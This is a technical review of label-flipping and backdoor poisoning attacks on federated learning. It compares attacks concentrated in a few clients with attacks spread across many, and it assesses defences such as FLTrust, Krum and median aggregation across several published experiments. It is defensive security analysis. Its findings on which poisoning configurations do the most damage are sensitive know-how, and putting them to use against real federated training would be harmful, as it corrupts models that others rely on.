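The names describe only which share is larger, not how large either share is. If all clients flip 90% of their labels, the attack is client-dominated, even though every client is heavily corrupted. It is also client-dominated if 30% of clients flip 20% of their labels, even though most clients are honest.

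For logistic regression, the flipping-dominated curve was lower, so an attacker would do better to corrupt a few clients heavily. The client-dominated curve was lower for the multilayer perceptron and, to a lesser extent, the convolutional network. For the support vector classifier, which type of corruption dominated made essentially no difference at any overall rate. Bhatnagar and colleagues add that for the other models, the difference between the two types can change with the overall rate.

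The two neural networks behaved as one would expect from the criterion *g*(ℓ)/ℓ for a model whose confidence is most sensitive to the first few wrong labels. Logistic regression showed the opposite pattern. Bhatnagar and colleagues do not explain why the models differed.

Training settings were chosen separately for each model. The LSTM used plain stochastic gradient descent, while the candidates for the perceptron and the convolutional network were Adam and RMSProp, which adjust the step size for each parameter. The models also differed in learning rate and may have differed in the number of local passes. All of these settings affect how much flipped labels change a client's update, so which kind of attack does more damage may depend on them as much as on the type of model.

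### Mirror pairs

Each dominance curve mixes attacks with quite different ratios of *c* to ℓ. At an overall rate of 15%, the only client-dominated point is 50% of clients flipping 30% of their labels, a ratio of about 1.7. At 16%, the only one is 80% of clients flipping 20%, a ratio of 4. If accuracy drops between these two points, the cause may be the extra percentage point of wrong labels or their spread across many more clients.

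At nine overall rates, a single curve has two points. For example, when 10% of all labels are wrong, the client-dominated curve includes both the attack where every client flips 10% of its labels and the attack where half the clients flip 20%.

The pooling does not favour either curve, since each point on one is paired with a point on the other that has *c* and ℓ exchanged, making 45 pairs in all. The direction of a large and consistent gap between the curves is therefore probably real for these runs. However, the curves obscure how the gap depends on the ratio between the two shares, which someone would need to know to predict the outcome of a different attack.

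A better analysis of the same data would take each pair separately. For two shares *a* and *b*, with *a* the larger, one could calculate

$$D(a, b) = A_m(a, b) - A_m(b, a)$$

where the first term is the model's accuracy under the spread attack and the second its accuracy under the concentrated one. A positive value means that the concentrated attack did more damage. Sorting the 45 differences by overall rate and by ratio would show where a model's preference is strong and where it reverses.

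Many of the pairs include an attack that few attackers could carry out. In 35 of the 45, the spread attack requires control of at least 60% of the clients. In the other ten, at most half of the clients are malicious in both attacks, and the overall rates range from 2% to 20%. Even the grid's lowest client share, 10%, is realistic only for small federations.

The ten balanced combinations that Bhatnagar and colleagues left out may matter too. In the voting example, the most efficient attack had both shares just above one half, and both extremes failed. Dominance curves can't show such a pattern because they compare only the two unbalanced sides. The grid allows the comparison at a few overall rates. At 36%, for example, it has 40% of clients flipping 90% of their labels, 60% flipping 60%, and 90% flipping 40%. The comparison would be most interesting for the two tree models, which come closest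 to voting.

#### One number of clients for each model

Bhatnagar and colleagues ran every attack with 10 clients and with 100. For each model, they drew the dominance curves only for the client count whose results looked smoother in their three-dimensional plots of accuracy.

This makes models harder to compare, because one model's curves may come from 10 clients with 6,000 images each and another's from 100 clients with 600 each. Clients with less data take fewer steps per pass and, depending on the model, fit their own labels more loosely or more erratically. Either difference could change which split does more damage.

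Choosing the smoother plot also tends to hide noise. An erratic surface is evidence that accuracy varies for reasons unrelated to the attack, and a reader who sees only the smooth case will underestimate that variation. Plotting both cases would also have let readers check whether a model was more accurate under the same split with 10 clients and with 100, which would make the result more credible.

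#### Noise

They report one accuracy for each combination, without repeated runs or error bars. The 10,000 test images add little uncertainty, since the standard error is 0.3 percentage points for a model that is right 90% of the time. But runs with identical settings can also differ in their starting parameters, the order of the batches and which labels the malicious clients flip, and the experiment doesn't measure how much these differences affect accuracy.

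Having 45 pairs helps somewhat, because random variation should push the differences in both directions. If the two splits were equally harmful and the 45 differences were independent, 30 or more would have the same sign about 4% of the time. With seven models, the chance of this happening in at least one is more than one in five. A slight lean in a single model is therefore weak evidence, but a large gap along most of the curve would be hard to attribute to chance.

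They don't make clear whether all clients took part in every round. Their printed algorithm has every client training each round, but their description of the server includes drawing clients at random. If the server did sample clients, a concentrated attack would vary more from round to round than a spread one, which makes repeated runs even more important.

#### The missing rule for new labels

Bhatnagar and colleagues don't specify which wrong label replaces a correct one. With ten digits, this makes an enormous difference at high flip rates.

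Suppose 60% of all labels are wrong. Under the inverse rule, every wrong label on an image of 0 is a 9, so these images are labeled 9 more often than 0, and a model that fits the pooled data well would get nearly everything wrong. If malicious clients instead choose among the nine wrong digits at random, each wrong digit makes up only about 6.7% of the labels on images of 0 and the correct digit makes up 40%, so a model that fits the pooled data well could still get nearly everything right.

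The rule also affects the comparison between splits, because it determines the flip share at which a client starts to teach wrong answers. As in the voting example, this threshold is just over 50% if each digit has one fixed wrong label and 90% if the wrong labels are random. In many of the grid's concentrated attacks, the malicious clients are past the first threshold but not the second. Without knowing the rule, another team could not be sure of reproducing the experiment, and readers would find it hard to tell whether a model withstood an attack or the attack was weak.

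#### Outlier detection

Bhatnagar and colleagues write in their description of the server that they implemented outlier detection to reject updates from malicious clients, but they do not say whether it was active during the attacks. Their conclusion lists analysing defensive strategies as future work, which suggests that it was not active.

If it was active, it probably worked mainly against concentrated attacks. A client that has flipped 90% of its labels produces a more unusual update than one that has flipped 10%, and a concentrated attack leaves more honest clients to compare it with. Rejecting such clients would make spread attacks look stronger by comparison, as in the neural network results. It would not explain why concentrated attacks harmed logistic regression more, and without the rejection that difference would, if anything, be larger.

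### Five organisations with different devices

The experiment in *Robust Federated Learning for execution time-based device model identification under label-flipping attack* was smaller, but its results at equal overall rates were much more dramatic. Five simulated organisations trained a multilayer perceptron to distinguish four models of Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. The data came from 55 of these computers, each of which repeatedly ran a function that generates random numbers. The researchers summarised the run times in each group of 1,000 runs with 13 statistics, such as the mean and the maximum.

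Different processors take different amounts of time, so the task is easy. After 90 rounds of FedAvg with one local pass per round, the model made 17 errors on about 550,000 test examples.

The researchers then made one, two or three of the organisations malicious, and had each flip 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its labels to a random wrong model. These twelve combinations include four pairs with the same overall rate, if one treats the organisations as equal in size:

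| Overall flip rate | Concentrated attack | FedAvg accuracy | Spread attack | FedAvg accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 organisation flips 50% | Above 0.9 | 2 organisations flip 25% | Above 0.9 |
| 15% | 1 organisation flips 75% | 0.2 to 0.4 | 3 organisations flip 25% | Above 0.9 |
| 20% | 1 organisation flips 100% | 0.2 to 0.4 | 2 organisations flip 50% | Above 0.9 |
| 30% | 2 organisations flip 75% | Near 0 | 3 organisations flip 50% | Above 0.9 |

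At 10%, neither attack did serious damage. In the other three pairs, the concentrated attack ruined the model, while the spread attack left it more than 90% accurate. For comparison, a program that always answered "Raspberry Pi 3 B+" would be right about 40% of the time, because 22 of the 55 computers were of that type.

The overall share of flipped labels was a poor guide to the damage. Three organisations flipping half their labels did far less harm than one organisation flipping three quarters, even though they corrupted twice as many labels overall (30% compared with 15%). The damage depended on whether the malicious organisations flipped at least 75% of their labels.

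That level might be critical because of how the flipped labels are distributed. With four classes and random wrong labels, each wrong label appears on a third of the flipped examples. At a flip share of 50%, half of the examples still have the correct label and about 17% have each wrong one. At 75%, all four labels are equally common, so the organisation's data contains no information about the right answer. Above 75%, the correct label is the rarest, so the model learns to avoid it.

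But this doesn't explain why one organisation out of five could lower accuracy by at least 60 points. If it held a fifth of the data and worsened the model's answers only on devices like those in its own data, accuracy would have fallen by about 20 points at most. Either the organisation held much more than a fifth of the data, or its updates also worsened the model's answers on devices that other organisations had labelled correctly.

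Both are possible, because the data was far from IID. Some organisations had only one of the four Raspberry Pi models, and others had two. If one organisation holds most of the examples of a given model, flipping 75% of its labels leaves almost no correct information about that model in the federation. Spreading the same number of flips over several organisations leaves a correct majority for every model. The concentrated attack would then do more damage, even to ordinary training on the pooled data.

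The organisations also became malicious in a fixed order, so the same one was malicious in every attack, and the same second and third organisations joined it in larger attacks. Each comparison therefore reflects which organisations were malicious as well as the shares, and a concentrated attack on a different organisation could have had a quite different result. The researchers don't report such tests.

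#### The same pairs under other aggregation rules

The researchers repeated the attacks with three other ways to combine the organisations' models. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the five values for each parameter instead of their average. With one malicious organisation, it kept accuracy at around 0.9 even at high flip shares. The spread attacks at overall rates of 15% and 20% also did little damage, so the large differences between concentrated and spread attacks at those rates almost disappeared. With two or three malicious organisations, accuracy still dropped once the flip share exceeded 50%, so the concentrated attack still did more damage at an overall rate of 30%.

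Zeno ranks organisations by how much their updates seem to reduce the model's error, then averages the highest-ranked updates. With one malicious organisation, its accuracy was 0.907 whatever the flip share. With two or three, accuracy fell at flip shares of 75% and 100% but stayed above 0.5. The median did better than Zeno up to a flip share of 50%, and Zeno did as well or better above that.

Krum, which keeps the single model closest to its neighbours and discards the rest, had an accuracy of 0.690 in every attack, whether spread or concentrated. It always selected the model from the same honest organisation, which recognised only two of the four kinds of Raspberry Pi. As a result, Krum lost more accuracy than FedAvg did under any of the spread attacks in the table.

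#### Two perceptrons, opposite results

Both experiments trained a multilayer perceptron with FedAvg. On MNIST, Bhatnagar and colleagues found that spreading flipped labels across many clients did more damage than concentrating them in a few, at the same overall flip rate. On the Raspberry Pi data, concentrating them did much more damage. The type of model alone therefore can't determine which attack is more harmful.

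The experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause. The MNIST clients had similar data, ten classes and ten rounds, while the organisations had different devices, four classes and 90 rounds. The number of local passes per round may also have been very different, since the organisations always made one.

Differences between the organisations' data are the most likely explanation, because they can make a single organisation indispensable. The large number of rounds with little local training should, if anything, have brought the organisations closer to the single-step case and narrowed the gap between the two splits. Shuffling the Raspberry Pi data among the five organisations and repeating the twelve attacks would test this explanation. If the concentrated attacks still did far more damage, uneven data could not be the main reason.

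### Intrusion detection

Intrusion detection systems monitor network traffic for signs of an attack. Each organisation sees only some of the attacks in circulation, which is a clear reason to train these systems together, but organisations also have good reason not to share their traffic.

*Systematic Analysis of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel, 2024) found that flipped labels could do significant damage, especially in targeted attacks, and that the damage depended on the training parameters and the dataset. A longer version, *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel, 2025), describes effects that range from severe to highly mitigated and reports that the attacks were difficult to mitigate when the clients' data differed.

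Their results are a reason not to treat any one experiment as typical. If the training parameters alone can determine whether an attack is severe, a comparison of spread and concentrated attacks under one set of parameters may not hold under another. Bhatnagar and colleagues used one set for each combination of model and number of clients. Lavaur and colleagues published their tools so that others can extend the tests to new models and datasets.

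In *Federated Learning Under Attack*, Nowroozi (2025) let adversaries modify varying amounts of their data in computer-network datasets. Label flipping did not significantly lower the accuracy of the server's model. Changing the input features instead of the labels was a subtler and more effective attack.

#### A forest with one malicious client

Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, also varied only the flip share, and measured both the malicious client's own model and the shared one. They divided CICIDS2017, a standard dataset of normal and hostile network traffic, among three clients. For each type of attack traffic, one client received 60% of the examples, so the clients' data differed, but all of them had some attack traffic.

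Each client trained a random forest of 100 trees to classify traffic as benign or hostile. The server combined all 300 trees into one forest, which classified traffic by majority vote. One client was malicious throughout.

The overall rates in the table assume that the three clients held equal amounts of data.

| Flip share of the malicious client | Overall flip rate | Accuracy of the merged forest | Accuracy of the malicious client's forest |
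|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 6.7% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 13.3% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 20% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

The merged forest hardly changed. Muallem and colleagues attribute this to the vote, in which 200 honest trees outnumber 100 corrupted ones. The honest clients' forests were more than 99.9% accurate, so their trees must have agreed on nearly every example, and the malicious client could not have changed many decisions even by flipping all of its labels. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how the flip share affects a merged forest in general, because the client share was too low for the flip share to matter.

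The last column is more informative because it shows how a single forest responds to a growing share of wrong labels. The forest lost 0.14 percentage points when the first 20% of labels were flipped, 2.2 more with the next 20%, and another 13.3 with the 20% after that. Because the harm grew faster than the share of flipped labels, an attacker would do better to concentrate the flips if the shared model's losses simply followed those of its members. In a vote, though, the extra harm matters only if there are enough malicious clients to affect the outcome.

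The 84% accuracy at a flip share of 60% is surprisingly high. Muallem and colleagues state that the malicious client reversed a random 60% of all its labels. With only two classes, most of the labels on any kind of traffic should then be wrong, and a forest trained on them should misclassify most examples. The client may instead have reversed only the labels of hostile traffic, as the paper's description of the effects might suggest. Hostile traffic makes up about a fifth of the collection, so the client's true flip share would then be much lower than 60%. Even a forest that called everything benign would be about 80% accurate. The results come from a single run, which Muallem and colleagues plan to repeat with different random seeds.

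They did not test a spread attack, but its effect can be estimated from the table. If all three clients flipped 20% of their labels, the overall rate would also be 20%. The malicious client's forest was still 99.8% accurate at that flip share, and a vote among three such forests would probably be about as accurate. In that case, neither concentrating the flips in one client nor spreading them across all three would do noticeable damage at an overall rate of 20%.

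To defeat the vote, an attacker would need to control two of the three clients and flip more than half of each one's labels, which is over 33% of all labels. A less accurate forest might fail at a lower rate. The random forests that Bhatnagar and colleagues trained on MNIST with 100 clients were only 71% accurate before any attack, so the votes of the uncorrupted trees must already have been split on many images, and a few corrupted trees could have changed the result.

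## Which labels are flipped, and who holds them

A targeted attacker flips the labels of only one class, so a client that holds few examples of that class has little to flip. The damage therefore depends on which clients are malicious as well as how many.

A useful measure is the source-class flip rate, σ, the share of all training examples of the source class that carry the attacker's target label. If client *k* holds $m_k$ examples of the source class and relabels a fraction $a_k$ of them, then

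$$\sigma = \frac{\sum_k m_k a_k}{\sum_k m_k}$$

If the source class makes up a fraction π of the training data, the overall flip rate *r* is πσ. For one class in one dataset, *r* is proportional to σ, so both rank attacks in the same order. But *r* is misleading for comparing different classes or kinds of attack. With ten equally common classes, flipping 5% of all labels evenly changes 5% of the labels in each class, while making the same number of flips in a single class changes half of its labels.

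The client share *c* can mislead even for one class in one dataset.

### Circles relabelled as donuts

Perifanis and Pavlidis, in *Federated Art Chase*, began with an image network they had trained to sort sketches into ten classes with 97.5% accuracy. Ten clients then trained it further on their own sketches over 50 rounds of FedAvg. They adjusted only the final layer, about 1.3% of the network's parameters, and left the rest (the "backbone") frozen. In each round, all ten clients made one pass over their data.

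The data were deliberately split unevenly, with each client holding between 1,015 and 1,890 sketches from seven to ten classes, in very different proportions. Each malicious client relabelled all its circles as donuts. Perifanis and Pavlidis measured the attack success rate on 500 test circles. The overall flip rates below can be calculated from the published counts.

| Malicious clients | Their share of the training data | Circles relabelled (σ) | Overall flip rate *r* | Attack success rate |
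|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| 1 of 10 | 9.8% | 2.2% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 34.3% | 64.3% | 7.2% | 12.6% |
| 5 of 10 | 50.1% | 21.4% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% | 11.2% | 97.8% |

The five malicious clients did no damage because they held only 296 of the 1,381 circles, while the three that did some damage held 888. A success rate of 0.6% amounts to three test images, the same as without an attack.

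Adding clients to a fixed malicious set can never lower σ, so this result doesn't mean that an attacker can do less harm by recruiting more clients. Perifanis and Pavlidis drew a new random set for each row, and the sets of three and five shared only one client. The published counts imply that the other two clients in the set of three held at least 45% of all circles between them, so much of the difference depends on whether the draw included those two.

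The comparison also doesn't show whether a spread-out or a concentrated attack is worse at the same σ. The three clients flipped about 21% of their labels and the five about 5%, so the smaller group also had the higher overall rate.

### Why a minority of flips can have no effect

Perifanis and Pavlidis argue that FedAvg with a frozen backbone approximately minimises the error on all clients' pooled data. "Donut" becomes the best answer for a circle only when most circles in that pool are labelled "donut".

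The same threshold appears in the theory of label noise. *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues, 2022) defines the tipping point as the noise level at which even an ideal classifier loses the correct classes. If the wrong labels of a class are spread evenly over *j* other classes, the tipping point is *j*/(*j* + 1), which gives the voting example's thresholds of 50% for one wrong label and 90% for nine. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) calls noise "class-preserving" if the most probable label for every input stays the same. Noise that makes wolves more likely to be labeled "dog" than "wolf" is not class-preserving.

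Ambiguous inputs tip earlier. Suppose that, with correct labels, a certain kind of sketch is a circle with probability *p* and a donut otherwise. If the attacker relabels a random share σ of circles, the probability of the label "circle" falls to *p*(1 − σ), and "donut" becomes more likely once

$$\sigma > 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

For an unmistakable circle, *p* is 1 and the threshold is 50%. The threshold falls to 29% at *p* = 0.7 and 17% at *p* = 0.6. Where two classes overlap a lot, the model should therefore gradually misclassify more of the source class as σ rises, starting with the examples hardest to tell from the other class.

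This account fits four of the five rows in the table but not the attack by three clients. Those clients relabelled 64.3% of the circles, well past the tipping point, but the model misclassified only 12.6% of the test circles. The success rate rose only from 11.8% to 12.6% over the last ten rounds of training. At that pace, it would have taken more than 400 further rounds to reach 50%.

The choice of sketches may explain part of the gap. Perifanis and Pavlidis gave the clients the sketches that were hardest for the starting model, so the relabelled circles were unusual. The model could learn to classify unusual circles as donuts without changing how it classified ordinary ones. The starting model had also already trained on 403 of the 500 test circles, which may have made its predictions for them harder to change.

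Local training may also have helped. Each client took roughly 8 to 14 steps between averaging rounds, and the final layer is a logistic model. In the log-odds example, more local steps protected a logistic model from a concentrated attack.

The experiment can't locate the threshold, because σ jumps from 21.4% to 64.3% and then to 100%. Each row also comes from a single run, so another random seed could noticeably change the 12.6%. The result for the attack by all ten clients is less doubtful. The attack's success rate passed 50% in round 6 and 80% in round 7, and overall accuracy fell by 9.7 percentage points, almost exactly the drop that losing one class in ten would cause.

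Perifanis and Pavlidis also tested a backdoor with the same sets of clients. Malicious clients added a small white pattern to a fifth of their sketches and relabelled them as donuts. This time five clients did more damage than three, with success rates of 31.3% and 21.9%. This is probably because no honest client held sketches with the pattern, so there were no correctly labelled examples to counteract the attacker's, and it mattered little which clients held the circles.

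### Trusting some clients more than others

In a second set of runs, Perifanis and Pavlidis replaced FedAvg with FLTrust, an aggregation rule for servers that have a small clean dataset of their own, in this case 1,000 sketches. In every round, the server trains a copy of the model on its own data and compares the resulting update with each client's. A client's trust score is the cosine of the angle between the two updates, or zero if the cosine is negative. The server rescales all client updates to the length of its own update and averages them, weighting each by the client's trust score rather than by the number of examples the client holds.

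FLTrust reduced the success rate of the three-client attack from 12.6% to 0.8% and raised accuracy from 96.5% to 97.6%. Every client had a positive score in every round, so none was excluded. Scores averaged 0.23 for the three malicious clients and 0.41 for the honest ones, which cut the malicious clients' combined weight from 34.3% to 19.0%.

A rough calculation suggests why this was enough. If the weight of each group's circles changed in proportion to the group's total weight, relabelled circles would drop from 64% of the total to about 45% and no longer be a majority. Rescaling the updates probably helped too, since it stops a client from gaining influence by sending an unusually large one.

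The five malicious clients in the harmless attack had a higher average trust score, 0.29, because nearly all their labels were correct. This kind of score reflects how much of a client's data is wrong, so a lightly corrupted client is harder to tell from an honest one. That did not matter here because those clients held too few circles to do damage.

When all ten clients were malicious, their FLTrust scores averaged 0.23, and the attack's final success rate was 97.8%, the same as under FedAvg. The scores set only the clients' relative weights, so the server was still averaging ten corrupted updates. FLTrust just delayed the attack, whose success rate passed 50% in round 9 instead of round 6.

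The test favoured FLTrust because the server's clean sketches came from the same source as the test images, and because the attackers did nothing to make their updates resemble honest ones.

### When client share equals relabelled share

Tolpegin and colleagues found that damage rose with the client share, which seems to contradict the donut result. The results differ because Tolpegin and colleagues divided their images among the clients at random and in equal amounts. When 20% of the clients relabelled their whole source class, about 20% of that class had the wrong label, so σ was equal to *c* in all their experiments.

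The table gives the loss of recall in percentage points, averaged over ten runs, for one attack on CIFAR-10 photographs and two on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing.

| Client share, and so σ | Dog to cat | Trouser to dress | Shirt to T-shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| 4% | 3.2 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 2.4 | 9.8 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 40.3 | 19.9 |
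| 40% | 69.2 | 45.4 | 39.0 |
| 50% | 69.2 | 42.0 | 43.4 |

Because σ is tied to *c*, the table can't show whether breadth or the relabelled share caused the damage. An experiment could separate the two by comparing 40% of clients relabelling half of their dog images with 20% relabelling all of theirs. Five years later, *GShield* (2025) still has malicious clients relabel every example of the source class, which again ties σ to *c* wherever clients hold similar data.

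The pattern for trousers looks more like a threshold than the pattern for dogs does, as one would expect if ambiguous examples are the first to be misclassified. Without an attack, the model mistook 200 test dogs for cats but only 18 pairs of trousers for dresses. However, Tolpegin and colleagues found no reliable link between how often a model confused two classes before an attack and how much damage the attack did. Relabelling aeroplanes as birds was often the most harmful of their CIFAR-10 attacks, although the unattacked model mistook aeroplanes for birds only 16 times.

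All three classes were also badly affected when σ was below 50%. This is partly because the server drew five clients each round, so σ varied between rounds. If 30% of all clients are malicious, they form a majority of the sample in about 15% of rounds, and if 40% are malicious, in about 31%. In those rounds, most of the source-class labels in use are wrong.

The model also depended strongly on the most recent rounds. With 10% of clients malicious, final recall for dogs averaged 57.5% if at least one malicious client took part in the last round and 73.1% if none did. When three or four more malicious clients took part than in the round before, recall could drop by 40 to 60 points. When the attackers stopped after round 75, the model soon recovered, and by round 200 its recall was roughly the same as without an attack. If a server samples clients, σ over the last few rounds may therefore matter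 more than σ over the whole population.

A majority rule can't explain every result in the table. When 40% of the clients were malicious, recall for dogs averaged zero, even though malicious clients should have formed a majority in the last round of only about three runs in ten. The networks in these runs trained all their layers from scratch, so flipped labels could also change the features they learned. The donut attackers could change only the final layer of an accurate model. This may be why relabelling a fifth of the source class lowered recall for dogs by 25 points but had no visible effect on circles.

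### Access and budget

An attacker may be able to change far more labels than it does. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) therefore define two quantities. Access, *k*, is the share of the training examples whose labels the attacker could alter, and the local budget, *b*, is the share of those it does alter. Their product, *k* × *b*, is the overall flip rate. It resembles *c* × *ℓ*, except that *k* counts examples instead of clients, so one client with 40% of the data gives the same access as four with 10% each.

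If the attacker flips labels at random, wide access brings no advantage in pooled training, where only the product of access and local budget matters. But an attacker who can tell which flips do the most harm benefits from having more labels to choose from. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi find that, at the same overall flip rate, broader access can do more damage than a larger local budget.

A toy calculation gives an idea of the size of this advantage. Suppose the harm from flipping a label varies evenly between 0 and 1 across the training set, and the attacker always flips the most harmful labels within its reach. The average harm per flip is then

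$$1 - \frac{b}{2}$$

At an overall flip rate of 10%, the possible combinations include these:

| Access *k* | Local budget *b* | Average harm per flip |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 20% | 0.90 |
| 100% | 10% | 0.95 |

An attacker that must flip every label it can reach does no better than one that flips labels at random. Doubling the number of labels it can choose from brings more than half of the possible gain, and expanding its access from half of the data to all of it adds very little.

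The advantage depends on how much the harm varies between examples, and experiments suggest it can vary a lot. Oyen and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial two-dimensional data. When they gave a random share of each class the same wrong label, the network remained accurate until about half of the labels were wrong. When they concentrated the wrong labels in the most damaging parts of the input space, accuracy fell significantly with only 10% or 20% of the labels wrong. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi report that well-chosen flips did much more damage than the same number of random ones. In their ten-class tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, changing 5% of the labels lowered accuracy by 10% to 19%.

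This is a reason to fear spread attacks that does not depend on how a model responds to a growing share of wrong labels. It may also explain why Bhatnagar and colleagues found concentrated attacks more harmful to logistic regression, while El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi found broad access more harmful. If the attackers in Bhatnagar and colleagues' experiment flipped labels at random, a wider choice of labels could not have helped them.

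The attacker in the second experiment was unusually well informed, since it could see the model's parameters and gradients at all times. It made a new selection in every epoch (one pass over the data). The proof that its selection is the best possible applies to logistic regression with plain averaging, and to one epoch at a time, so the selections together may not do the most damage over a whole training run.

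Federated training differs from this set-up in ways that have opposite effects on the value of breadth. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi drew the attacker's examples afresh from the whole dataset in every epoch and restored the correct labels afterwards. Over 200 epochs, an attacker with 10% access would almost certainly have handled every example. A malicious client in a federation keeps the same data throughout, so an attacker with few clients has less choice of examples than the same *k* gave in their experiments. That should make breadth more valuable.

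However, a FedAvg client takes many steps before reporting to the server, and a label that was worth flipping at the first step may not be worth flipping at the last. El Mestari and colleagues had clients make four to seven local passes per round. According to their analysis, if the clients' data differ strongly, the drift caused by those passes can outweigh the direct effect of the wrong labels. Ranking flips by their immediate effect would then predict the final damage poorly. The advantage of broad access is well supported for a single averaged step, but in their main experiments El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi do not test it on fixed clients with long local training.

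For a targeted attack, the malicious clients' access to data must also be measured within the source class. In the donut experiment, the five malicious clients had access to half of the sketches but only about a fifth of the circles.

### Image generators

A classifier outputs the most likely label, so its answer can stay the same even when a minority of the training labels are wrong. But if a fifth of the images labelled "2" are really threes, an image generator that has learned the data faithfully will draw a three about one time in five when a user asks for a two.

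Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, study this case. A conditional GAN (generative adversarial network) learns to produce images of a requested class by training against a second network that tries to tell real images from generated ones. Malicious clients relabel a source class as a target class, and in one version of the attack they also give their source-class examples extra weight, *w*, in training. Shah and Ghosh combine these into an effective poisoning strength

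$$\beta = \frac{\sigma w\,\pi_s}{\pi_t + \sigma w\,\pi_s}$$

where $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$ are the frequencies of the source and target classes. With equal-sized clients that hold similar data, σ is the client share times the share of source-class labels that each malicious client flips. Only the product enters the formula, so it implies that breadth and per-client relabelling are interchangeable. If the two classes are equally common and *w* is 1, relabelling every source example gives a β of 0.5, because the correctly labelled target images are still there.

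In this model, the generator's output for the target class is a mixture of (1 − β) target images and β source images. Write $P_s$ and $P_t$ for the true distributions of the two classes and $\tilde P_t$ for the mixture. Shah and Ghosh prove that for small β

$$D(P_s \Vert \tilde P_t) \approx D(P_s \Vert P_t) - \beta\,\chi^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad D(P_t \Vert \tilde P_t) \approx \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\chi^2$$

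*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the second distribution predicts samples from the first, and χ² is another measure of how different the two classes are. The first formula describes the damage to the model, whose output for the target class approaches the source class in proportion to β. The second describes how far that output departs from the true target class, which a defender might look for. This departure grows only with the square of β because mixing in source images makes some images more likely and others less likely, and these changes cancel out to first order when averaged over real target images.

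The second result holds only if the two classes overlap. If no image could belong to both, $D(P_t \Vert \tilde P_t)$ would be exactly −ln(1 − β), which is about β for small β. The deviation would then grow linearly as well, and the attack would be easier to notice than the theorem implies.

Shah and Ghosh tested the formulas with 50 clients on three image datasets and describe the damage as approximately linear in β and the deviation as approximately quadratic. The damage grew roughly in line with β, but the measured deviation does not look quadratic. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, five ordinary malicious clients (β = 0.09) raised the deviation from 0.4 to 39.9. A quadratic curve through the value for 50 such clients, 82.1, would predict about 3. The deviation then fell to 23.0 with ten clients before rising again. Similar rises and falls appear at the same client counts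 in all three datasets, so the datasets may not provide three independent confirmations.

Attacks with equal β did not do equal damage either, as the FEMNIST results show:

| β | Malicious clients | Weight *w* | Damage (fall in $D(P_s \Vert \tilde P_t)$) | Deviation from the true target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 33 |
| 0.33 | 25 | 1 | 65 | 40 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 5 | 31 | 38 |
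| 0.50 | 50 | 1 | 79 | 82 |

At the same β, many ordinary clients did two and a half to three times as much damage as a few clients that gave their flipped examples extra weight. Shah and Ghosh call the divergences at equal β "numerically similar", which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

The formula somewhat overstates the effect of extra weight, because a malicious client that counts some examples five times also divides by a larger total, and the server gives it no larger share of the average. With ten equally common classes, ten such clients would reach a β of about 0.43 in pooled training instead of 0.5. This correction is too small to explain the gap. On MNIST, 35 ordinary clients with a β of 0.41 still did about twice as much damage as the ten with extra weight. Long local training is a more plausible cause, since a client that has already learned to draw threes as twos may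 change little when it sees more such examples.

A defender would have to check the target class to notice any of this. Shah and Ghosh also measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for better images. In the strongest attack on FEMNIST, the distance rose only 6% across all classes together, from 28.4 to 30.1, but nearly tripled for the target class, from 31.7 to 89.4.

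Every malicious client relabelled its entire source class, so the experiments never varied the share of that class each client flipped. The results suggest that spreading the attack across more clients does more damage than giving a few clients extra weight, but the experiments don't test whether 40 clients that relabel half of their threes do as much damage as 20 that relabel all of them.

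## Corrupted clients versus corrupted samples in theory

Experiments measure the damage an attack does under one training procedure, while a theorem can set a limit on how well any procedure could do against the worst attack of a given size. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) proves such a limit for corrupted clients and corrupted samples together.

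They consider *n* clients with *m* examples each. The attacker can change all the data at *f* of the clients and *b* of the *m* examples at every other client, and the server doesn't know which clients or examples these are. The lowest error that any algorithm can guarantee is then of the order of

$$\frac{f\,\zeta^2}{n\,\mu} + \frac{b\,\sigma^2}{m\,\mu}$$

The error here is the model's average loss on the honest clients' uncorrupted examples, minus the lowest average loss that any model could have on them. The other symbols describe the honest data and the model:

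- ζ² is the variation between clients: the average squared distance between one honest client's gradient and the average gradient of all honest clients.
- σ² is the variation within a client: the average squared distance between the gradient for one example and the client's average gradient. (It has nothing to do with the source-class flip rate, which also had the symbol σ.)
- μ is a curvature constant. The larger it is, the more steeply the loss rises away from its minimum, and the less a given disturbance to the gradients can shift the model.

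When *b* = 0, the attack is fully concentrated, with a client share *c* of *f*/*n* and a flip share ℓ of up to 100%. When *f* = 0, it is fully spread, since every client has a share *b*/*m* of bad examples. The first term therefore represents the effect of a concentrated attack, and the second represents the effect of a spread one.

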